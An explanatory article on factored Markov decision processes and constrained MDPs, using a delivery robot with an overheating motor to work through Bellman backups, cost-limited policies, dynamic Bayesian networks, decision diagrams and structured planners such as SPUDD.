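# Factored Markov decision processes: compact models of how a system changes, and their use in safety constraints

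## Markov decision processes, cost limits and the problem of too many states

A factored Markov decision process is a mathematical model for making a series of decisions with uncertain results. It describes a system by several variables, such as a robot's position, battery charge and motor temperature, and records for each variable only the few others that affect its next value. The underlying Markov decision process (MDP) came from operations research in the 1950s. Planning researchers in artificial intelligence took it up in earnest in the 1990s, and the factored versions grew out of their habit of describing a situation by its features.

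The factored form matters for safety because a safety limit often depends on only some of the variables. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that overheats after too many consecutive movements. The arm's target location does not affect the risk of overheating, so a model of that risk can leave it out.

### States, actions and the Bellman backup

A delivery robot carries parcels around an office building, and its motor can overheat. At each step the robot is in some *state*, a description of everything that matters for the decision. To begin with, the state is just whether the motor is cool or hot. The robot then takes an *action*, either driving or resting. The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The *reward* $R(s, a)$ measures how useful the step was, for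 example by the number of parcels delivered.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends, with fixed probabilities, only on the present state and action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (1999) that this is a property of the model, not of the system. If a motor that has run for ten minutes heats faster than one that has just started, the designer can restore the property by adding the running time to the state, though this increases the number of states.

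A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state and time step. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps over which rewards count. A policy's *expected total reward* is the sum of the rewards over the horizon, averaged over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. For problems with no natural end, modellers usually keep the sum finite by adding a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$.

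Suppose the motor behaves as follows. The cost column plays no part until a safety limit comes in.

| Motor now | Action | Reward | Cost | Chance that the motor is hot at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cool | drive | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| cool | rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| hot | drive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| hot | rest | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

Richard Bellman's method for finding the best policy works backwards from the end. Write $V_t(s)$ for the best expected total reward from state $s$ with $t$ steps left, and set $V_0 = 0$. Then

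$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big].$$

With one step left the robot should drive in either state, which gives $V_1(\text{cool}) = 3$ and $V_1(\text{hot}) = 1$. One application of the formula, a *Bellman backup*, turns these into values for two steps left:

- cool, drive: 3 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2
- cool, rest: 0 + 1 × 3 = 3
- hot, drive: 1 + 1 × 1 = 2
- hot, rest: 0 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6

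So $V_2(\text{cool}) = 5.2$ and $V_2(\text{hot}) = 2.6$. When the motor is hot, resting is better with two steps left, although driving was better with one step left. After $H$ rounds of backups, the planner has a single policy that is best from every starting state, and this policy can be deterministic.

### Adding a cost limit

Driving with a hot motor damages it. A *constrained MDP* can represent this damage with a second signal, the *cost* $C(s,a)$, which is separate from the reward. If the damage were instead subtracted from the reward as a penalty, somebody would have to decide how many parcels a damaged motor is worth. A constrained MDP also has a *cost limit* $d$, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most $d$.

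Suppose the robot's motor starts cool, with two steps to go and a limit of 0.1 on expected cost. The robot should drive first, which brings a reward of 3 and no cost. If the motor is still cool, it should drive again, also at no cost. The remaining choice is whether to drive on the last step if the motor is hot, which happens with probability 0.4. Let $q$ be the probability of driving in that case. The expected cost is then $0.4q$ and the expected reward is $4.8 + 0.4q$. Setting $q = 1$ gives a cost of 0.4, four times the limit, while $q = 0$ leaves the whole allowance unused. The best choice is $q = 0.25$, which uses up the limit and earns 4.9. No policy without randomisation can earn as much within the limit. Simão and colleagues work through the general case, in which chance leads with probability $p$ to a state where the rewarding action costs 1. If the limit $d$ is no larger than $p$,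 the best policy takes that action with probability $d/p$.

The figure 0.25 depends on the 0.4. Had the robot started hot with one step left, the same limit would allow it to drive with a probability of only 0.1. The right behaviour in a state now depends on how likely the robot was to reach it. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) explain in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that Bellman's principle can fail for this reason, so a planner can no longer simply work backwards.

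A well-chosen penalty does not fix the simpler method. Suppose the robot loses $\lambda$ units of reward for each unit of cost. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the best policy always drives on that last hot step and breaks the limit, and if $\lambda$ is above 1, it never does. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every value of $q$ scores the same, so the penalised problem gives no reason to choose 0.25. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) argues more generally that the constrained optimum is one of many solutions of the penalised problem, and that the others may violate the constraint or use less than the allowed cost.

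Engineers may dislike a robot that makes random choices about its motor, since such choices are hard to explain and to account for afterwards. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* covers long-run averages instead of totals, for systems in which every deterministic policy settles into a single recurring set of states. In these systems, with $K$ cost constraints, some optimal policy randomises in at most $K$ states, so a single constraint requires randomness in at most one state. Ruling out randomness altogether can make the problem hard to solve. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* includes a proof that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

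With randomisation allowed, the problem becomes tractable through a change of unknowns. The *occupancy measure* $y_t(s,a)$ of a policy is the probability that at step $t$ the system is in state $s$ and the policy takes action $a$. Added up over the steps, it gives the expected number of times that each state-action pair occurs. Expected reward and expected cost are both plain weighted sums of these numbers, which leads to a *linear program*, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

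$$\max_{y \ge 0} \sum_{t,s,a} y_t(s,a)\,R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t,s,a} y_t(s,a)\,C(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_a y_1(s,a) = \mu(s), \qquad \sum_a y_t(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,y_{t-1}(s',a') \ \text{ for } t \ge 2.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. The last line requires the probability of being in a state to equal the total probability of moving into it from the step before. Standard solvers handle such programs in time polynomial in their size. The solution gives the policy $\pi_t(a \mid s) = y_t(s,a) / \sum_{a'} y_t(s,a')$. If the denominator is zero, the policy never reaches state $s$ at step $t$, and *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that any choice of action will do.

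In the robot example, the solution assigns probability 1 to driving while cool at the first step. At the second step, it assigns 0.6 to driving while cool, 0.1 to driving while hot and 0.3 to resting while hot. The expected cost is 0.1 and the expected reward is 3 + 1.8 + 0.1 = 4.9. Dividing 0.1 by (0.1 + 0.3) recovers the 0.25 probability of driving when the robot is hot.

### What a limit on expected cost leaves open

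Under this optimal policy, nine runs in ten have zero cost. The tenth has a cost of 1, which is ten times the limit, yet the policy still counts as safe. When costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that a run of a safe policy has at most a $1/k$ chance of costing $k$ times the limit or more. This is weak protection against disasters, since one that costs a hundred times the limit could still happen in one run in a hundred.

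Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode and compared the mean cost with the average over the worst tenth of episodes. That tail average was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on the mean, so their high tail averages reflect generally poor constraint satisfaction. Only one algorithm met the limit on the mean, with a mean cost of 19, yet its tail average was 139. Pushing the algorithms to reduce cost further did not help in the navigation tasks where they tried it, because the reward collapsed before the tail average came within the limit. Stricter internal limits did work on two simulated locomotion tasks.

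Other definitions of safety give stronger guarantees than a limit on expected total cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven definitions, including a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, a limit on total cost that holds in every run (with probability 1), and a limit on the cost at every step. The expected total remains popular because it has the same mathematical form as the reward, which makes the linear program possible.

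A cost limit can also enforce a bound on probability. The chance of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so if each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.01, any policy that meets the limit has at most a 1% chance of an unsafe run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost of this kind but states that the two conditions are not equivalent. For example, a policy that takes ten unsafe steps in one run out of a hundred, and none in the others, meets the probability bound but has an expected cost of 0.1, ten times the limit.

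Guarantees for systems that learn often include a phrase such as "with 95% probability". In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this probability refers to the randomness in the learning process. The guarantee limits only the *expected* cost, so a single run can exceed the limit even when the guarantee holds.

### Why the number of states explodes

Two states are enough to explain a backup, but a robot's planner needs many more. It also has to track whether the battery is low, whether a parcel is on board, whether the robot is at the depot or out on its round, and whether a parcel is waiting at each of, say, eleven doors. With the motor, that makes fifteen yes-or-no variables. A state gives a value to every variable, so each new binary variable doubles the number of states, and $n$ binary variables give $2^n$ states. Fifteen give 32,768. Variables with more values increase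 the number faster. The office robot in Boutilier and colleagues' example has only six variables, two with five values and four with two, but it has 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 states.

A *flat model* lists every full state. For each action, it needs a table with a row for every present state and a column for every next state. This table has 160,000 entries for the office robot and about 1.07 billion for the delivery robot. Adding five binary variables to the delivery robot's model would raise that to 1.1 trillion entries, or nearly nine terabytes at eight bytes each. Software can skip the many entries that are zero, but the value function and the policy still need an entry for every state.

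The amount of computation grows in the same way. A round of backups takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|$ operations, for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. That is about two billion operations for the fifteen-variable robot with its two actions, which a modern computer can manage, but about $2 \times 10^{18}$ for a robot with thirty variables. The linear program has one unknown for each combination of state, action and time step, which is about 3.3 million for fifteen variables and a horizon of fifty.

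The demand for data may be the worst of the three, because real robots are slow. If the probabilities aren't known in advance, they have to be estimated, and in a flat model an observation in one state gives no information about any other. A hundred trials of each action in each of the 32,768 states, at one step per second, would take 76 days, even if the robot could jump straight to any state it needed to test. With twenty variables it would take more than six years. The main bound that Efroni and colleagues prove for learning under a cost limit also allows the total overrun of the limit during learning to grow with the square root of the number of states.

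Most of this effort goes into recording the same facts repeatedly. The flat model has separate rows for when a parcel is waiting at the seventh door and when one isn't, even though this has no bearing on whether the motor heats up. The relevant notion is *conditional independence*. Two things are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them gives no further information about the other. Boutilier (2000), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a robot that moves five metres. Its final location may depend on where it started, but once the starting point is known, the load it carries makes no difference.

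The delivery robot's next motor temperature is independent of the waiting parcels only given the current temperature and the robot's action. Without that information, someone who finds the motor hot can guess that the robot has been driving, and hence that fewer parcels are still waiting. But if the motor is cool now and the robot drives, the chance of a hot motor at the next step is 0.4 whatever parcels are waiting. If a new parcel turns up at the seventh door with probability 0.2, independently of the heating, the chance of both events is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Four probabilities therefore describe how the motor heats, one for each combination of temperature and action, and a dynamic Bayesian network can store them in that form. The flat model repeats each of the four across 16,384 states.

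## How a dynamic Bayesian network stores the transition probabilities

A *dynamic Bayesian network* is a graph with two copies of every state variable, one for the present step and one for the next. Arrows run from present variables to the next-step variables whose probabilities they affect. The variables with arrows into a next-step variable are its *parents*, and each next-step variable has a table with one row for every combination of its parents' values. For a motor that is either cool or hot, the only parent of the next temperature is the present temperature, so the table for driving has two rows.

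These networks began as a tool for prediction. *A Model for Reasoning About Persistence and Causation* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) encoded knowledge of causes and effects in a network, along with knowledge of how facts tend to persist over time. Craig Boutilier, Richard Dearden and Moisés Goldszmidt brought the networks into decision-making in 1995. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) credits that work with the idea of representing a large MDP by a factored model. The longer version of the 1995 work, *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 2000), describes each action by a network and stores the probabilities and rewards in decision trees.

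### The product formula

Let the state variables be $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and write $x_i'$ for the next value of $X_i$. A factored MDP finds the probability of a full next state by taking one entry from each variable's table and multiplying them:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P\big(x_i' \mid \text{parents of } X_i',\, a\big),$$

where the parents take the values they have in $s$. The formula assumes that a variable's parents contain everything in the present state that bears on its next value. It also assumes that, given the full present state and the action, the next values of different variables are independent of one another. This does not make the variables independent over a longer period. If a robot's cooling fan stops now, the motor is more likely to be hot several steps later, so over a whole run the two are closely related.

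Rewards and costs get similar treatment, except that their parts add up instead of multiplying. The reward is a sum of local functions,

$$R(s,a) = \sum_j R_j(s[U_j], a),$$

where $U_j$ is a small set of variables and $s[U_j]$ stands for their values in $s$. The cost $C(s,a)$ has the same form. The office robot that Boutilier and colleagues use in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* loses 3 points while a coffee request is outstanding, 2 while there is undelivered mail, and up to 4 for an untidy laboratory. A single table over the four variables involved would have 40 entries, but the three penalties can be written down separately and added.

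### The delivery robot in six variables

A fuller model of the delivery robot has a motor with three temperatures (cool, warm and hot) and a fan that cools it. The floor has 20 cells in four rows of five. The robot has six actions: driving one cell north, south, east or west, handling a parcel, and resting. Handling picks up a parcel if the robot is empty and at the depot. If the robot is loaded and at the target cell, handling always drops the parcel there, and the target moves at random to one of the other 19 cells. Otherwise, handling does not change the load or the target.

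Some simplifications keep the parent lists short. The fan cuts out and restarts at random. Every cell has a charging pad, so resting affects the battery the same way wherever the robot is. The robot can drive even at the lowest battery level. The cost is 1 for each step in which the motor is hot, whatever the robot is doing.

The six variables have 3 × 2 × 2 × 20 × 20 × 5 = 24,000 combinations of values. The table below shows the number of *free parameters* for one action, the probabilities that somebody has to specify. Each row of probabilities must sum to 1, so the last entry in a row follows from the others.

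| Variable | Values | Parents | Rows | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor temperature T | 3 | T, F | 6 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Fan F | 2 | F | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Battery B | 5 | B | 5 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Position P | 20 | P | 20 | 20 × 19 = 380 |
| Load L | 2 | L, P, G | 800 | 800 × 1 = 800 |
| Target G | 20 | G, L, P | 800 | 800 × 19 = 15,200 |

That makes 16,414 parameters per action and 98,484 for all six. A flat model has 24,000 rows per action, each with 23,999 free entries. Over the six actions, that comes to about 3.46 billion parameters, roughly 35,000 times as many. The cost function needs only three numbers, one for each motor temperature, while a flat list over states and actions would have 144,000.

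The motor's table for any of the four driving actions might look like this:

| Motor now | Fan now | Next: cool | Next: warm | Next: hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cool | on | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| cool | off | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| warm | on | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| warm | off | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| hot | on | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| hot | off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the robot is in cell 7 with a parcel for cell 12. Its motor is warm, its fan is on and its battery is at level 4, and it drives east. The motor's table gives a probability of 0.1 that the motor becomes hot. Assume that the fan stays on with probability 0.9, the battery drops one level with probability 0.2, and the move to cell 8 succeeds with probability 0.9. The load and target cannot change while the robot drives, so each contributes a factor of 1. The probability that the robot ends up in cell 8 with a hot motor, the fan still on, the battery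 at level 3, and the load and target unchanged is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.0162.

The probability that the motor is hot at the next step, whatever the next values of the other five variables, is the 0.1 in the motor's own table. Summing the product over all possible next values of those variables turns each of their factors into 1, so only the motor's factor remains.

Nearly 93% of the parameters for each action belong to the target, and most of them record that nothing happens. Under five of the six actions, the load and the target never change, so each needs only its own previous value as a parent. Giving each action its own parent lists reduces these five actions to 796 parameters each, and the total from 98,484 to 20,394. In *The Frame Problem and Bayesian Network Action Representations*, Boutilier and Goldszmidt relate this to the *frame problem*, an old difficulty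 in artificial intelligence of having to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. In their simplest remedy, the user specifies only the changes and software fills in the tables for the rest.

A modeller can also draw a single network with the action as an additional parent. This avoids repeating facts that hold under every action, but it merges the parent lists. If one action's effect on a variable depends on $X$ and another's depends on $Z$, the variable has both $X$ and $Z$ as parents under every action. An ordinary table then has more rows than the tables in the separate networks combined.

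### Dependence that holds only in some contexts

Even for handling, most rows in the load's table repeat one another. When the robot is empty, the target has no bearing on whether it picks up a parcel, yet the table has a separate row for each of the 20 targets. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, gave this kind of regularity a formal definition. Variables $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$ in the context $c$, where $c$ fixes the values of some other variables, if

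$$P(X \mid Z, c, Y) = P(X \mid Z, c) \quad \text{whenever } P(Y, Z, c) > 0.$$

The graph cannot show that a parent matters only for some values of another parent, because an arrow is either present or absent for all values. In one example, a variable has three binary parents, and one value of the first parent makes the other two irrelevant. The full table has eight rows, but five are enough. Guestrin and colleagues describe a larger case, a factory cell that may receive parts from any other cell. When the work order is for a cylindrical part, only the cells with a lathe matter.

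A *decision tree* stores such a table as a sequence of tests, with a probability distribution at the end of each branch. For the load under handling, the tree first tests whether the robot is loaded. If the robot is empty, the tree then tests only whether it is at the depot, which gives two leaves. If the robot is loaded, the tree branches on its 20 possible positions and tests for each whether the target is that cell, which gives 40 more. The tree therefore has 42 leaves, compared with 800 rows in the table. A similar tree for the target has 60 leaves and needs 1,140 free parameters instead of 15,200.

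Trees also make it easy to see which parents matter in a given context. A program removes the branches that contradict the context, and any parent that no longer appears in a test is irrelevant there. Boutilier, Friedman and their co-authors prove that this procedure never discards a parent that matters. It may keep one that doesn't, because the order of the tests can hide an independence in the probabilities.

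Trees are inefficient for conditions joined by "or". If a probability applies whenever $a$, $b$ or $c$ is true, a tree has to repeat it on three branches, along with any tests that follow. An *algebraic decision diagram* removes this repetition. It is built from a tree of yes-or-no tests that checks the variables in the same order on every branch, by merging identical parts and deleting any test whose two outcomes lead to the same place. *SPUDD* (Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a factory robot that bolts two parts together, where success depends on seven binary variables. The full table has 128 entries, a tree needs 11 tests and 12 leaves, and the diagram needs seven tests and two leaves. Planning algorithms can work directly on such trees and diagrams, without listing the states.

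The fixed order can also be a drawback. A diagram needs yes-or-no variables, so the robot's position and its target each become a five-digit binary number. Checking whether two such numbers are equal takes 15 tests if the diagram compares them digit by digit. It takes 93 if all the position digits come before the target digits, because the diagram then has to distinguish every possible position. With $k$ digits, the two orders take $3k$ and $3 \cdot 2^k - 3$ tests. Hoey and colleagues note that a diagram can be exponentially larger or smaller than a well-chosen tree, though their early results suggested that the bad cases are rare in practice.

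Some newer formulations do not center on parents. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) uses a function that assigns an identifier to each combination of state, action and variable. All combinations with the same identifier share one distribution. A list of parents is the special case in which the identifier is the parents' values. The function can also test whether the robot is at its target, whereas an ordinary table must list every pair of cells to do so.

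Independent causes call for a different shortcut, called a *noisy-OR*. Suppose that a sunny floor, a ramp and a heavy parcel can each overheat a motor on their own, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The motor stays safe only if none of the causes that are present takes effect, so with all three present it overheats with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.496. In general,

$$P(\text{overheats}) = 1 - \prod_{j \,\text{present}} (1 - p_j).$$

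A noisy-OR needs only ten numbers for ten possible causes, where a full table has 1,024 rows. A tree would usually be no smaller than the table here, since every cause affects the probability in every context. However, a noisy-OR assumes that the causes act independently. If a heavy parcel is dangerous only on a ramp, a noisy-OR gives the wrong probabilities and a tree would be a better choice.

### When two variables change together

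The product formula fits the delivery robot only because dropping a parcel at the target always succeeds. Suppose instead that the parcel sticks in one attempt out of ten. Either the parcel leaves and the target changes, or both stay as they were. The load's table and the target's table can each correctly give a probability of 0.1 for no change, but multiplying them gives the wrong joint probabilities. The formula assigns 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to keeping the parcel while the target changes, and another 0.09 to delivering it while the target stays the same, although neither can happen. It assigns only 0.01, instead of 0.1, to the real failure, in which both stay the same.

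An arrow within the same time step solves this. If the next load $L'$ becomes a parent of the next target $G'$, the probability of the pair is

$$P(l', g' \mid s, a) = P(l' \mid s, a)\, P(g' \mid l', s, a).$$

The extra parent doubles the target's table for handling to 30,400 parameters. Merging load and target into a single variable with 40 values would also work, and either way the two need 31,200 parameters in total.

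In this case, however, the arrow makes another one unnecessary. A robot that was loaded and is now empty must have made a delivery, so the target's table no longer needs to include the position. With only $G$, $L$ and $L'$ as parents, the table has 80 rows and 1,520 free parameters, a tenth of the 15,200 in the original model. An arrow within a time step can therefore be worth adding even when the original tables are correct.

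Another option is to add a variable for the event. In Boutilier and colleagues' office example, the robot has a 0.3 probability of spilling its coffee when it leaves the hallway, and if it spills the coffee while carrying mail, it has an even chance of losing the mail too. The event variable then has three values: nothing lost (0.7), only the coffee lost (0.15), or both lost (0.15). Given the value of this variable, the coffee and the mail each depend on it but not on each other. Boutilier and colleagues also report a result by Michael Littman that any network with arrows within a step can be converted into one without them, with only a polynomial increase in size. The conversion introduces artificial actions and variables with no physical meaning, so people are unlikely to write models that way by hand.

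Many papers leave these arrows out. *SPUDD* excludes them for simplicity, and Guestrin and colleagues omit them from their main exposition, though their method can handle them with a small modification. Anyone who applies such a method to a safety problem has to check that no single event changes two variables at once. If a power fault could stop the fan and jam the motor together, separate tables would greatly underestimate the chance of both happening.

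### Languages for writing the models

People rarely type these tables in by hand. Two languages in common use are the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language (RDDL), which comes from planning research, and the language of PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic systems. According to the survey *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025), RDDL was new for the uncertainty track of the 2011 International Planning Competition, and many planning programs accept it. Its variables are templates, so a modeller can write one rule for whether a parcel is waiting at a door and apply it to eleven doors or to a thousand. In 2000, Boutilier had called the lack of such general statements one of the most glaring weaknesses of factored models.

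An RDDL model is semantically a dynamic Bayesian network with a node for the reward, according to pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description*. The network may have intermediate layers between one step and the next, which can hold event variables like the one for the spilled coffee. *pyRDDLGym* (2022) introduces the software, which turns an RDDL description into a simulated environment for programs that learn by trial and error. Developers usually write such environments directly in a programming language, since a learning program doesn't need to see the model. An environment built from RDDL, however, has an explicit factored description.

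A PRISM model consists of modules, each with its own variables, and describes behaviour through commands. The third row of the motor's table, with the temperatures numbered 0 to 2 and the fan's "on" written as 1, becomes

`[east] T=1 & F=1 -> 0.3:(T'=0) + 0.6:(T'=1) + 0.1:(T'=2);`

The part before the arrow is a condition, which may refer to variables in any module. The part after the arrow lists the possible changes with their probabilities, and these changes affect only the module's own variables. When several modules have commands with the same label, such as `east`, the modules execute them together and PRISM multiplies their probabilities, as in the product formula. Variables that change together can go in the same module, where one command can list their joint outcomes.

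Listing outcomes this way works well for correlated changes but wastes space on independent ones. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a machine that sprays ten parts, each of which takes the paint with probability 0.9. A network needs ten numbers, while a list of complete outcomes has 1,024 entries.

### What makes a model compact

The size of a factored model depends mainly on the number of parents per variable. With $n$ binary variables and at most $k$ parents each, the tables together have at most $n2^k$ rows per action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks describe this in *Planning Under Uncertainty* as "locally exponential" in the number of parents and "globally linear" in the number of variables. Adding five binary variables that depend only on themselves to the delivery robot's model would multiply the number of states by 32 but add only ten parameters per action.

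A standard example is a ring of computers, where each is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed. In Guestrin and colleagues' version, a working machine keeps working with probability 0.95 if its neighbour is working and 0.475 if it isn't. Each machine has two parents, itself and that neighbour, so its table has four rows per action. A ring of 40 machines therefore needs 160 rows per action, although it has about 1.1 trillion states.

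The savings shrink as the parent lists grow. If every next-step variable depends on every present one, $n$ binary variables need $n2^n$ rows, about 490,000 for fifteen variables. That is still far below the 1.07 billion entries of the flat table, because the model still treats the next values as independent given the present state. If arrows within the time step are also unrestricted, the network becomes as large as the flat table, and it saves space only if its tables have some internal regularity that a tree or diagram can exploit.

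The number of parents a variable has depends on how the modeller describes the system. Suppose the modeller numbers the temperatures 0, 1 and 2 and the cells 1 to 20, and replaces the motor temperature T by $D = (T + P) \bmod 3$, the remainder when the sum of temperature and position is divided by 3. No information is lost, since $T = (D - P) \bmod 3$, and there are still 24,000 states with the same behaviour. But the next value of $D$ depends on the present value of $D$, the fan, the present position and the next position, and the dependence on the next position requires an arrow within the time step. The table for $D$ has 3 × 2 × 20 × 20 = 2,400 rows and 4,800 free parameters, compared with 12 free parameters in the table for T. Adding the battery, load and target to the sum would make $D$ depend on every variable in the model.

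Engineers wouldn't choose $D$ deliberately, but a measurement can have much the same effect. A thermometer on the outside of the robot's casing responds to both the motor and the sunshine in the robot's current cell. If the model contains that reading instead of the motor's own temperature, predicting the reading requires knowing the robot's position. Replacing T with $D$ also enlarges the cost table, from three entries that depend only on T to 60 that depend on both $D$ and P. A limit on overheating then appears to involve the robot's position.

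## Computing policies from a factored model

A Bellman backup averages the value function over every possible next state, and a flat planner repeats this for each present state. In a factored model, averaging takes much less computation when the function depends on few variables. Let $h$ equal 1 when the delivery robot's motor is hot and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $h$ after a step of driving is the last column of the motor's table. That column has six numbers, one for each combination of temperature and fan, whereas a flat planner would compute one for each of the 24,000 states.

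In general, if $h$ depends on a set of variables $C$, its expected next value is

$$g(s) = \sum_{c'} h(c') \prod_{i \in C} P\big(c_i' \mid \text{parents of } X_i',\, a\big),$$

because the factors for all the other variables sum to 1. Guestrin and colleagues call $g$ the *backprojection* of $h$. It depends only on the parents of the variables in $C$. If the network has arrows within a time step, it depends on every present variable with a path to them.

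A planner can backproject $g$ again to look two steps ahead. Suppose the motor is warm and the fan is on. After one step of driving, the motor is cool, warm or hot with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the fan is still on with probability 0.9. The chance of a hot motor after a second step is therefore

0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4) + 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.142.

No other variables are parents of temperature or fan, so six numbers are enough however far ahead the planner looks. In the ring of 40 computers, by contrast, a machine's status depends on two machines one step earlier, three machines two steps earlier, and all 40 machines 39 steps earlier. A table of a function of all 40 machines would have about 1.1 trillion entries.

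Choosing between actions can also make the value depend jointly on variables that have no influence on one another. Suppose the robot earns a reward for each delivery and receives a penalty for each step with a hot motor. The deliveries depend on load, position and target, and the penalty depends on temperature and fan. For a fixed sequence of actions, the value is the sum of a delivery function and a motor function. But suppose the robot can choose between driving now, which is worth 2 if the target is near and 0.5 if it is far, less 1 if the motor is hot, and resting, which is worth 0. With the target near, the best action is worth 2 with a cool motor and 1 with a hot one. With the target far, it is worth 0.5 with a cool motor and 0 with a hot one. A hot motor thus lowers the value by 1 when the target is near and by 0.5 when it is far. In a sum of a delivery function and a motor function,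 the drop would be the same in both cases, so the exact value function needs a joint table over all five variables. That table has 4,800 entries, whereas separate tables would have 800 and 6.

Guestrin and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr that even trivial factored MDPs may have a value function that lacks the model's structure. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, some factored MDPs also have no compact encoding of the best policy. Planners therefore look for regularities in the exact value function, approximate it with a simpler function, or avoid writing it down.

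### Backups on trees and diagrams

Many states may share the same value even when the value function involves many variables. *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction* (1995) introduced *structured policy iteration*, which uses these shared values to avoid listing every state. Policy iteration alternates between computing the value of the current policy and improving the policy. The structured version, which Boutilier and colleagues developed further, represents both the policy and its value as decision trees, and the planner does one calculation per leaf.

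For example, with one step left, the tree for the motor's cost tests only whether the motor is hot. The cost is 1 if it is and 0 otherwise. To find the expected cost of driving with two steps left, the planner replaces the test on the next temperature with the tree that gives that temperature's probabilities, computes the expected cost at each leaf, and adds the present cost. The new tree covers all 24,000 states with five leaves. If the motor is cool, the expected cost over the two steps is 0 whether the fan is on or off, so the tree doesn't test the fan there. The expected cost for a warm motor is 0.1 with the fan on and 0.4 with it off, and for a hot motor it is 1.6 with the fan on and 2 with it off.

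When there are several actions, the planner builds one such tree for each action, overlays the trees, and keeps the largest value in every region. Overlaying the trees can split leaves, which is how the result comes to depend jointly on motor and delivery. The planner then merges neighbouring leaves that have the same value.

SPUDD, the planner that Hoey and colleagues built, does the same work with algebraic decision diagrams. In their factory example, two parts are worth 10 if they are connected and painted, 5 if they are connected but unpainted, and nothing otherwise. Bolting leaves the parts connected with probability 0.9, provided they were already connected or the conditions for bolting are right. One backup for the bolting action goes as follows:

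- The planner relabels the variables in the value diagram as next-step variables.
- It multiplies the diagram by the probabilities for "connected at the next step" and sums over yes and no. Where bolting can work, this leaves 9 if the parts will be painted and 4.5 if they won't.
- It does the same for the paint. If bolting leaves the paint as it was, "will be painted" becomes "is painted".
- It multiplies by the discount factor of 0.9 and adds the present reward.

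The result has only five different values (18.1, 9.05, 8.1, 4.05 and 0), although its eight variables have 256 combinations. The planner repeats this calculation for every action and takes the maximum of the diagrams.

Hoey and colleagues compared the sizes of trees and diagrams on larger versions of the factory problem. SPUDD had to convert three-valued variables into pairs of yes-or-no variables, which adds some unreachable states, whereas the runs that produced the trees could use the three-valued variables directly.

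| States after conversion | Tests in the diagram | Tests in the tree | Time with diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 828 | 6,721 | 78 s |
| 2.1 million | 2,169 | 31,676 | 279 s |
| 33.6 million | 4,711 | 138,056 | 3,609 s |
| 268 million | 7,431 | too large to run | 14,652 s |

In the largest problem, the value function takes only 238 different values. Ordinary value iteration needed 895 seconds on the smallest problem and ran out of memory on all but the two smallest. These times come from a 300 MHz computer with one gigabyte of memory, so the comparisons are now more informative than the times themselves. By 2000, Boutilier had reported exact solutions for problems with up to a billion states.

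Hoey and colleagues also added a variable that had no effect on the rest of the model and was not affected by it. The final diagram stayed the same size, but the running time rose from 279 to 462 seconds because SPUDD multiplies some of the probability diagrams together in advance, and these products included the irrelevant variable. Removing irrelevant variables before planning is therefore worthwhile, even with a planner that would eventually eliminate them.

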